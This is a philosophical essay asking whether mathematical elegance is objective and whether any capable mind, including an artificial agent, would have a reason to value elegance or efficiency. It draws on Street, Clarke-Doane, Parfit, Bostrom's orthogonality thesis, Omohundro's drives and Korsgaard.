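In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how people could know anything about mathematical objects, which have no effect on them. Field later restated the problem, in a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, as a demand to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts about numbers, if they do. Trees reflect light into people's eyes, which helps to explain why beliefs about trees are mostly true, but numbers don't affect people in any such way. Field allows the realist to assume that the mathematical beliefs are true and reasonable, so the explanation doesn't have to persuade a sceptic. But he thinks that if an explanation seems impossible even in principle, people should become less confident that mathematical objects exist.

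Part of this challenge is easy to meet for elegance. A longer written proof takes longer to read, so its length can affect a reader's judgement through ordinary physical causes. It is harder to explain how a reader could detect that proving much from little makes a proof good. If that is a further fact with no effects, readers would have enjoyed Euclid's proof just as much without it.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives the challenge an evolutionary form. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were inclined to protect themselves, care for their children and return favours, and these inclinations strongly influenced what people now judge to be good. A realist has to explain how this process relates to the objective truth about value.

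Street argues that if natural selection influenced our values in a way unrelated to independent truths about value, our values are probably mostly wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. In her view, careful reflection doesn't help, because people can only test some of their values against others, and natural selection influenced them all.

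Realists could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street thinks a better explanation is that valuing certain things made people behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those things were really valuable. Similarly, a Venus flytrap closes on insects because this helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, without perceiving that it ought to. Street prefers her explanation partly because it is simpler, since it doesn't require independent truths about value.

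Her dilemma is at least as hard for someone who believes in objective elegance. Brains that enjoyed grasping a situation with little effort would have saved time and energy, and mathematical training could then have directed that enjoyment towards proofs. If neither process had anything to do with objective elegance, mathematicians' taste would match it only by coincidence. If the realist says that our ancestors benefited from detecting elegance, the obvious answer is that they needed to detect only what was short, quick or easy to remember.

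Mathematical beliefs themselves seem to be in a better position, but it is less clear than it first appears that evolution gave people access to facts about numbers. If three wolves enter a thicket and two come out, someone who believes that 3 − 2 = 0 may walk in and be killed. The belief that 3 − 2 = 1 seems to be useful because it is true. But the danger comes from the remaining wolf, and one can say that a wolf is still in the thicket without mentioning numbers.

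The handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street's argument, that if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. This response applies to Street's own appeal to simplicity, since evolution presumably influenced people's preference for simple explanations too. She can answer that she and her opponents share this standard, whether or not it is objective. That makes her argument effective against them, but not against a mind with different standards.

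### Enoch's third factor

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) agrees that the realist must explain the match, and offers an evolutionary explanation. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog that summarises his paper, points out that two things can be correlated without one causing or constituting the other. For example, sales of ice cream rise with cases of sunburn because sunny weather increases both.

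Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, and if survival is good, what helped them survive tends to be good too. So their values would tend to be right, even though the facts about value did not influence those values.

Field's version of the challenge lets the realist assume that the beliefs in question are true, including the belief that survival is good. Biologists similarly rely on eyesight when they explain why eyesight is reliable. A more serious objection than circularity is that people with very different values could use the same method. Street imagines people who had evolved to be more like social insects, caring little for their own survival except when it was useful to the community. They could assume that serving the community is good and explain their own reliability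 in the same way. Each group would find its own explanation satisfactory, but neither explanation would help an outsider decide which group was right.

A believer in objective elegance could copy Enoch's method by assuming that economy of thought is good. Limited brains came to enjoy economical arguments, so the arguments they enjoy tend to be good. This explains why enjoyment matches goodness for economy, though not for depth or unexpectedness. But the explanation works just as well if economy is good only because it saves time and memory, so it doesn't support the idea that elegance has final value, or any value for a mind that isn't short of time or memory.

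Clarke-Doane has a different objection to evolutionary arguments, which people sometimes state as the claim that we would have had the same moral beliefs even if the moral truth had been different. Basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been different, just as 7 could not have failed to be prime. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether we could easily have had different beliefs. Scientific taste probably could easily have been different, since astronomers once found ellipses ugly compared with circles.

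### Many geometries

Some philosophers meet the reliability challenge by positing more mathematical facts. Suppose two lines cross a third at points one metre apart, and the inside angles on one side of the third line are 90 and 89 degrees. Do the two lines ever meet?

Two straight lines extend from the ends of a one-metre segment, on the same side of it, at interior angles of 90 and 89 degrees. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that they meet, because the angles add up to less than 180 degrees, and the meeting point is about 57 metres away. In hyperbolic geometry, which Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed in the nineteenth century, the lines may not meet. On a hyperbolic plane with a radius of curvature of one metre, they would meet only if the second angle were less than about 40 degrees.

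If either Euclidean or hyperbolic geometry is consistent, so is the other. Hyperbolic geometry can be modelled within Euclidean geometry by using the points inside a disc and counting as "lines" its diameters and the circular arcs that meet its edge at right angles. With a suitable definition of distance, these Euclidean objects obey the rules of hyperbolic geometry, so any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also appear in Euclidean geometry. Physicists can ask which geometry describes physical space, but Clarke-Doane argues in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that in pure mathematics there is nothing left to discover about which is correct, because the parallel postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones.

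Mark Balaguer extended this attitude to the rest of mathematics in *Platonism and Anti-Platonism in Mathematics* (1998). On his view, a form of mathematical pluralism, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent theory describes some of them. This makes the match between beliefs and facts much less mysterious, because a mathematician who had accepted different consistent axioms would still have been right, but about different objects.

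A computer searching for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic would either eventually find one or never find one. But Kurt Gödel's work implies that if the axioms are consistent, adding the false claim that they are inconsistent creates no contradiction. If every consistent theory were equally true, a theory according to which the search succeeds would be as true as one according to which it fails, and pluralists could no longer say which theories are consistent. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, therefore exempts arithmetic from pluralism, which leaves Euclid's theorem about primes objective in every sense relevant here.

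If pluralism is right about the rest, mathematicians can't use truth to choose which systems to study, because there are truths about all of them. Hadari and Koberda, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, treat the statements that mathematicians accept and the questions they consider important as separate parts of mathematical practice. They observe that most possible propositions would interest few mathematicians. Elegance may help mathematicians choose which propositions to study, but that is a choice of subject, and a mind that chose a different subject would not be making a mathematical mistake.

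### What to do when the facts are in

Clarke-Doane concludes that realism and objectivity, which most philosophers treat as the same thing, can conflict. He uses "realism" to mean that there are facts independent of minds, and he calls a question objective only if it has a single answer. Questions that are not objective lack a single answer in roughly the way that "are these two events simultaneous?" lacks one in the theory of relativity. Pluralists can explain mathematical knowledge better if there are more mathematical facts, but then fewer questions have a single answer.

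His distinction applies well to simplicity. Program length on a given machine does not depend on opinion, but two machines can rank the same strings differently, so there is no single answer to which string is simpler. The existence claim can therefore be true without giving two minds a reason to rank the strings in the same order.

Clarke-Doane then applies pluralism to morality. Suppose you ought to kill one person to save five. We can define another property, ought*, which is like ought except that you ought* not to kill the one. You might know all the facts about both properties and still have to decide whether to kill. In geometry, it is enough to say that the lines meet in one system and not in the other. But you can't both kill the person and not kill them, so the practical question must have one answer, even though no fact determines it. He concludes that practical questions are objective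 in his sense, but that realism about them is false.

An editor with room for only one proof faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose Euclid's proof is more elegant by a standard that favours economy, and Euler's is more elegant* by a standard that favours proofs that reveal more. The editor may know both facts and still not know which proof to print.

One reply is that "ought" or "elegant" might pick out a more natural property than its rivals, in Lewis's and Sider's sense. Clarke-Doane answers that if naturalness is a norm, there is also a rival norm, naturalness*, and the question returns. If it isn't a norm, it has no bearing on what to do. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the foods that one community likes all contain a particular chemical element.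 That community's word picks out a more natural property, but this doesn't give the community better taste. Similarly, even if physics singled out one universal machine as the most natural, that alone would not make short programs on that machine worth wanting.

A realist can also reply that knowing what you ought to do, all things considered, is settling what to do. If so, being able to define ought* doesn't make it a serious rival. Clarke-Doane responds that "settles" either reports a fact, in which case there is also a rival relation, settles*, or expresses a commitment, which is more than knowing a fact. The realist can reject this choice, since the regress begins only if inventing a rival concept is enough to raise a real doubt. Eklund, in *The Normative Pluriverse*, takes the underlying challenge seriously but criticises Clarke-Doane's presentation of it and sees serious problems in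 normative pluralism. Elegance is an easier case, because almost no one thinks that judging a proof elegant settles whether to print it.

### Agreement among ideal thinkers

Some realists hope that disagreement about values would disappear among people who thought well enough. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were not affected by distorting influences. As evidence, he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions in ethics agree about which acts are wrong. He also thought that if people would disagree deeply even in these conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise truths about value.

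Convergence of this kind isn't sufficient for objectivity. A thousand thinkers who start with the same values and reason perfectly from them may all reach the same conclusions. A thousand who start with the values of Street's insect-like people may also agree among themselves, but the two groups might never agree with each other. Removing distorting influences helps only if we can identify them independently. If a distorting influence is defined as whatever keeps people from agreeing, ideal thinkers will agree whatever the truth is.

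Agreement isn't necessary for objectivity either. A long program either is or isn't the shortest one that produces its output, but reasoners who work from fixed axioms can't always prove which. If they had to guess, they would guess differently, and some would be right. Parfit assumes his ideal thinkers know all the facts that aren't about value, which would include this one, but truths about value might be similarly out of their reach.

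Parfit's concern about deep disagreement therefore applies mainly to the claim that any intelligence would recognise elegance. If ideal mathematicians never agreed about elegance, it could still exist objectively, but it would be hard to maintain that every capable mind detects it. Agreement would be better evidence that thinkers were detecting the same thing if they began with different values. For example, if reflective people and Street's insect-like people both came to think that strangers' suffering matters, natural selection would be a less plausible explanation because their histories differ. For elegance, the corresponding evidence would be a shared preference among minds that differ in memory, training and need to save effort.

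## Whether recognising elegance or efficiency gives a reason to pursue it

Other minds might agree with mathematicians about which proofs are elegant and still not care about elegance. A customs officer can learn to tell expensive wine from cheap without wanting to drink either. So even good evidence that any capable mind would recognise elegance would not show that recognising it gives that mind a reason to pursue it.

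### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a story about a species that eats, mates and trades only so that it can make heaps with the correct number of pebbles. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they are sure that 23 and 29 are correct and that 8 is absurd. A leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103.

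The story never names the pattern, but readers soon noticed that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime. So the pebble-sorters respond to something objective, and they were wrong about 91 whatever they believed at the time. A visitor who can divide could work out the pattern and would probably judge large heaps better than they do, but would still have no wish to build a heap of 101 pebbles.

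It is reasonable to expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to recognise primes, but nothing in the pebble-sorters' story gives it a reason to care about them. The pebble-sorters, however, assume that the machine would see at a glance which heaps are correct and then rewrite its own goals to match, even if someone had built it to make heaps of 91.

Defenders of the valuation claim may object that calling a number "prime" only describes it, whereas calling a proof "elegant" praises it. If praising something involves being drawn to it, no one could sincerely judge a proof elegant and remain indifferent to it. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether evaluative judgements work this way.

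### Judging without caring

Internalists hold that moral judgements themselves motivate people. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argues that someone who judges it right to do something will be motivated to do it, unless she is being irrational, as people can be when they are depressed or exhausted. He points out that when a good person's moral judgement changes, her motivation reliably changes too. If she intends to vote for one party and an argument convinces her the night before that she should vote for the other, she will normally switch her vote. Externalists, who think motivation comes from something besides the judgement, have to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty or about their children.

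The externalist David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), appeals to the amoralist, who knows what morality requires and asks why he should care. Such a person seems possible. Internalists often reply that he judges only what other people call right. Smith compares him to a woman, blind from birth, who identifies colours with a device. She can sort red objects from green ones as accurately as anyone, but that doesn't settle whether she has the same concept of red as people who see it.

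A program might sort a thousand unfamiliar proofs into elegant and inelegant exactly as a panel of mathematicians would, yet never prefer the elegant ones. An externalist can say that the program recognises elegance as well as the panel does but lacks their taste. An internalist about elegance would say that it recognises only which proofs mathematicians call elegant. Internalism would therefore connect recognition with motivation, but it would make it harder to show that every capable mind recognises elegance, because accurate sorting would no longer count as recognising it.

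Internalism is also less plausible for elegance than for morality. Smith's thesis concerns judgements about what to do, and "this proof is elegant" is not such a judgement. Someone can sincerely call an opera beautiful and choose not to see it without being irrational.

Having a reason also differs from being motivated. A man who wants to poison his neighbour would be acting coherently if he bought poison, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts desire-based theories, on which an agent's desires can make it true that he ought to intend the means, with value-based theories, on which this depends on whether the end is worth pursuing. A realist about elegance can use a value-based theory to say that the indifferent program has a reason to prefer elegant proofs and fails to respond to it. The program's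 behaviour could not refute this. But the realist still has to show that elegance is worth pursuing for an agent with no interest in it, and the program's accuracy doesn't help to show that.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the pebble-sorters' assumption about intelligent machines. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

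Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if everyone who fully grasped a moral fact were moved by it, an agent could plan very well without being able to grasp such facts, or could have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. The same is true of facts about elegance, if there are any.

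An agent can use simplicity constantly without valuing it. Armstrong's *Arguing orthogonality, published form* cites AIXI, a theoretical agent that no one could build, as an example of extreme intelligence that could have almost any goal. AIXI predicts the future with Solomonoff's method, which gives more weight to shorter programs, and then chooses the action it expects to earn the most reward. The reward could be for anything, including writing the longest possible proofs.

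*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating the possibility of such minds as evidence that they are likely. Their possibility refutes the claim that every capable agent that detects elegance will pursue it, but not the claim that most will.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense but doubt it for general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Suppose a machine can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its Go opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that winning by bribery is dishonourable, or that some things matter more than Go. A machine that can reflect in this way might also come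 to think that elegance is worth pursuing.

Recognising elegance or efficiency might give a reason to pursue it, but being able to question one's goals doesn't determine whether it does. A pebble-sorter who cares about making correct heaps will probably ask, when she reflects on her life, whether she has made enough of them. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but this doesn't show that all reflective minds would end up with the same goals.

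### Efficient for what?

Efficiency seems to matter to more agents than elegance does, because everyone who does anything uses time or energy. But a plan is efficient only relative to a goal. Suppose a heat pump uses 1 kilowatt of electricity to deliver 3 kilowatts of heat, by drawing in warmth from outside, and an electric heater uses 3 kilowatts to deliver the same amount. Anna wants to put 12 kilowatt-hours of heat into her house using as little electricity as possible. Ben recycles old batteries and needs to drain 12 kilowatt-hours from one as quickly as possible so that he can open it safely. The heat pump is better for Anna because it uses 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity instead of 12, while the heater is better for Ben because it drains the battery in 4 hours instead of 12.

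| Machine | Electricity Anna needs | Time Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | **4 kilowatt-hours** | 12 hours |
| Electric heater | 12 kilowatt-hours | **4 hours** |

A heat pump and a heater would each take four hours to heat Anna's house, but the heat pump would use less energy. Anna wants to save energy, so the heat pump is better for her, while the heater is better for Ben because he wants to use energy up.

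People often choose an inefficient method on purpose, so Ben's wish to save time doesn't show that every agent wants to save something. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but this gives a golfer no reason to pick it up, because she wants to get it there with a club. She wants to use fewer strokes, but strokes matter only because the players agreed to count them.

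### Omohundro's efficiency drive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that nearly every goal favours efficiency. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Finding a better search algorithm would take some effort once and then help in every later game, so the robot has a reason to look for one early. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that the robot will act on it unless something explicitly opposes it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he claims that the same pressures apply whatever the system's goal and however engineers built it.

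He adds a rule for dividing resources, the resource balance principle. Each part of a system should get resources until a little more would contribute equally everywhere. Suppose the robot has ten hours to study, and that x hours on openings add 12√x expected wins while y hours on endgames add 6√y. A little more study then adds wins at a rate of

6/√x for openings and 3/√y for endgames

These rates are equal when x = 4y, so the robot should spend eight hours on openings and two on endgames. It can then expect about 42.4 extra wins, compared with 40.2 if it divides the time equally. A robot with the two formulas swapped would follow the same principle but spend two hours on openings and eight on endgames.

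In *Paper on the nature of self improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro also applies the principle to theorems and concepts, arguing that the drive for efficiency governs a system's choice of language and logic. A robot that needed mathematics would therefore keep theorems that were very useful for the space they took up, which is close to what mathematicians mean by achieving much with little. But it would delete Euclid's proof as soon as using that space for something else would help it win more games.

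### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to improve itself, since that would delay the milk. If finding a quicker route takes five minutes and saves two minutes a trip, the search saves time overall only if the agent makes at least three trips. Omohundro's argument applies best to agents that will keep doing similar things for a long time.

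Efficiency may not help even a patient agent. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what promoting a goal is. If promoting a goal means making it more probable, a quicker method does not promote a goal the agent was certain to achieve anyway.

Gallow also tests claims about common means mathematically, using an imaginary agent, Sia, with random desires. Each way the world might turn out gets a value independently of the others, and a value above the average is as likely as one equally far below it. Suppose the average is 5, and Sia gives 7 to the outcome of improving her algorithm and 4 to the outcome of carrying on as before. Reflecting both values about the average gives 3 and 6, which reverses her preference. The reflected values are just as likely as the original ones, so she is equally likely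 to prefer either option. The same reasoning applies to any one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences.

In other situations, Gallow finds some common tendencies. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or allow more choices later. For example, suppose she will see five prizes, one a day, and may take only one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she will probably wait, because there is a four in five chance that her favourite is not the first.

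Gallow doesn't test the efficient use of resources, but saving fuel or memory often keeps options open, so the prize example gives Omohundro some support. The preference for leaving less to chance may count against Omohundro, because an agent can't easily predict what it will do after redesigning its own algorithms.

These results depend heavily on how Gallow assigns the desires. An agent that wants to win at chess gives the same value to all outcomes with the same number of wins, however else they differ. Desires assigned separately to each outcome almost never follow this pattern, so we can learn little from the model about goals that someone could state in a sentence. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Omohundro's argument still seems right for goals that involve a lot of similar work with limited resources.

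### What acting requires

This gives most agents an instrumental reason to be efficient, but the valuation claim is about every agent. Korsgaard offers the most ambitious defence of that claim, holding that taking effective means is part of what it is to act. Most philosophers think that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but Korsgaard (2008) observes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that they have said little about why.

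Korsgaard argues that deciding on an end includes committing oneself to the means, and that this separates a decision from a wish. Suppose a man says he has decided to learn Greek. He owns a grammar and nothing prevents him from studying it, but after a year he has never opened it. It is hard to believe that he decided to learn Greek rather than merely wished he knew it. On Korsgaard's view, a creature that lacked this commitment to means would not be an agent at all. If she is right, the requirement to take the means to one's ends applies to people, aliens and machines alike, whatever they enjoy or desire.

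Enoch replies in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) by imagining a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but lacks the aim supposedly essential to action. He asks why a shmagent should want to become an agent. Korsgaard's defenders answer that anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating about what to do, and so is already an agent. This is a good answer to a person who raises the question, but it doesn't give a system that never asks any reason to become an agent.

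Korsgaard also qualifies her conclusion, arguing that people are required to take the means to their ends only if other principles direct them to adopt certain ends. So the pebble-sorters would first have to justify sorting pebbles, and a defender of elegance would have to justify wanting elegant proofs.

A bigger problem is that effective means need not be the most efficient ones. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, states the principle as a requirement to take the means necessary for one's ends. Suppose a woman has decided to post a letter today, the post office closes in an hour, and she can get there by routes that take 10, 14 or 30 minutes. She has to go to the post office, but she doesn't have to take any particular route. If she takes the longest one, she still posts the letter, and no one could say that she had never really decided to.

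### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for searching only until you find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer of at least £300,000. If she receives offers of £250,000, £262,000 and £305,000, she takes the third and never learns whether a later buyer would have paid £320,000.

A seller who accepts an offer without waiting for more can still be described as efficient, because waiting takes time. But to find the best moment to stop waiting, she would have to estimate what future buyers might pay, which also takes time. She could then ask how much effort to put into the estimate, and so on. Like any agent with limited time, she eventually has to stop without having shown that this is the best point to stop.

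The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), arguing that it can be rational to turn down something better even when it requires no extra sacrifice. A person who has had a good lunch may decline a snack she knows she would enjoy, because she is fine as she is. Critics reply that her choice makes sense only if she sees some advantage in declining, such as avoiding greed. Slote thinks she can rationally decline just because she is content with what she has.

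Suppose a mathematician has a correct twelve-page proof, and a colleague offers her a correct three-page proof of the same theorem. She has a reason to take the shorter one if she wants to teach the theorem or save paper, but if she needed only to know that the theorem is true, she can keep her own. Critics of Slote could accept this, since the shorter proof isn't better for her purpose. Anyone who claims that she still has a reason to take it must assume that elegance is valuable for its own sake, and Korsgaard's account of action doesn't imply that it is.

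### From means to end

An agent could still come to value elegance for its own sake because it was useful. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill gives the example of money, which people first want for what it buys and may come to want for itself. If short arguments saved our ancestors effort, the pleasure people took in them could have outlasted the need to save effort, just as people still enjoy sweet drinks that contain no sugar.

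An agent can also need something constantly without coming to value it for its own sake. Bostrom notes that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but one would not normally say that people have a drive to do it. He adds that people often value their own survival for its own sake, whereas engineers could design an artificial agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its other goals. Engineers could likewise design an agent that values elegance only as a means to its other goals.

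Training could also produce the opposite taste. Suppose engineers give a system 100 points for each correct proof and subtract a point for every line. A 20-line proof earns 80 points and a 60-line proof earns 40, so the system learns to write short proofs, and it might come to prefer them even when its proofs aren't being scored. If the engineers added a point for every line instead, the same proofs would earn 120 and 160, and the system would learn to pad its proofs. In both cases, it could tell equally well which proof was shorter.

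The tastes a species evolves also depend on its circumstances. Yudkowsky suggests that the pebble-sorters' passion may have begun by accident and grown through runaway sexual selection, in which a taste and the trait it favours reinforce each other, as may have happened with the peacock's tail. A taste for economical arguments has a less accidental origin, because any mind with limited memory can benefit from them. It might therefore be common among intelligent species, but a species with different needs could do without it.

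None of this makes it a mistake to love elegance. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard separates whether something is good as an end from whether its goodness depends on anything else. An elegant proof might be good as an end, not merely as a way to save time, but only because people take an interest in it. Someone who loves such proofs would then be right to pursue them for their own sake, though a mind that took no interest in them would not be missing anything.

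A mind that came to love elegance might not keep that love either. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. But he makes an exception for goals that take up a lot of memory and will rarely affect a decision, so an agent could delete its love of elegance to be more efficient. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all.

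### Rival concepts

Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a difficulty even for those who think that recognising value gives everyone a reason to act. He considers communities whose words for "right" and "ought" guide action just as ours do but apply to different acts. Suppose, similarly, that alien archivists with enormous memories distrust every shortcut. They call a proof "brell" if it writes out every case separately. They praise and teach brell proofs and print them first, much as mathematicians do with elegant ones.

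The archivists and the mathematicians may disagree if a word's role in guiding choices determines what it refers to. "Brell" and "elegant" would then refer to the same property, and at least one community would be wrong about which proofs have it. Otherwise, both communities may be right about different properties. The mathematicians can say they have a reason to print Euclid's proof. The archivists can agree and add that they have a reason* to print a longer one, where "reason*" is the word they use to guide their own decisions. Each side can ask which consideration really counts only by using its own word for what counts.

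Eklund thinks this situation threatens realists who believe that reality itself favours one way of acting, unless they can show that the situation is impossible. It would not trouble Clarke-Doane, who holds that the facts do not settle practical questions. The idea that a word's role determines its reference may help the realist with "ought", which does little except guide action. It helps less with "elegant", which also describes a proof as economical. A proof with a thousand separate cases would not become elegant just because the archivists printed it first. The archivists could learn to apply the mathematicians' word correctly to new proofs and still choose the brell ones.
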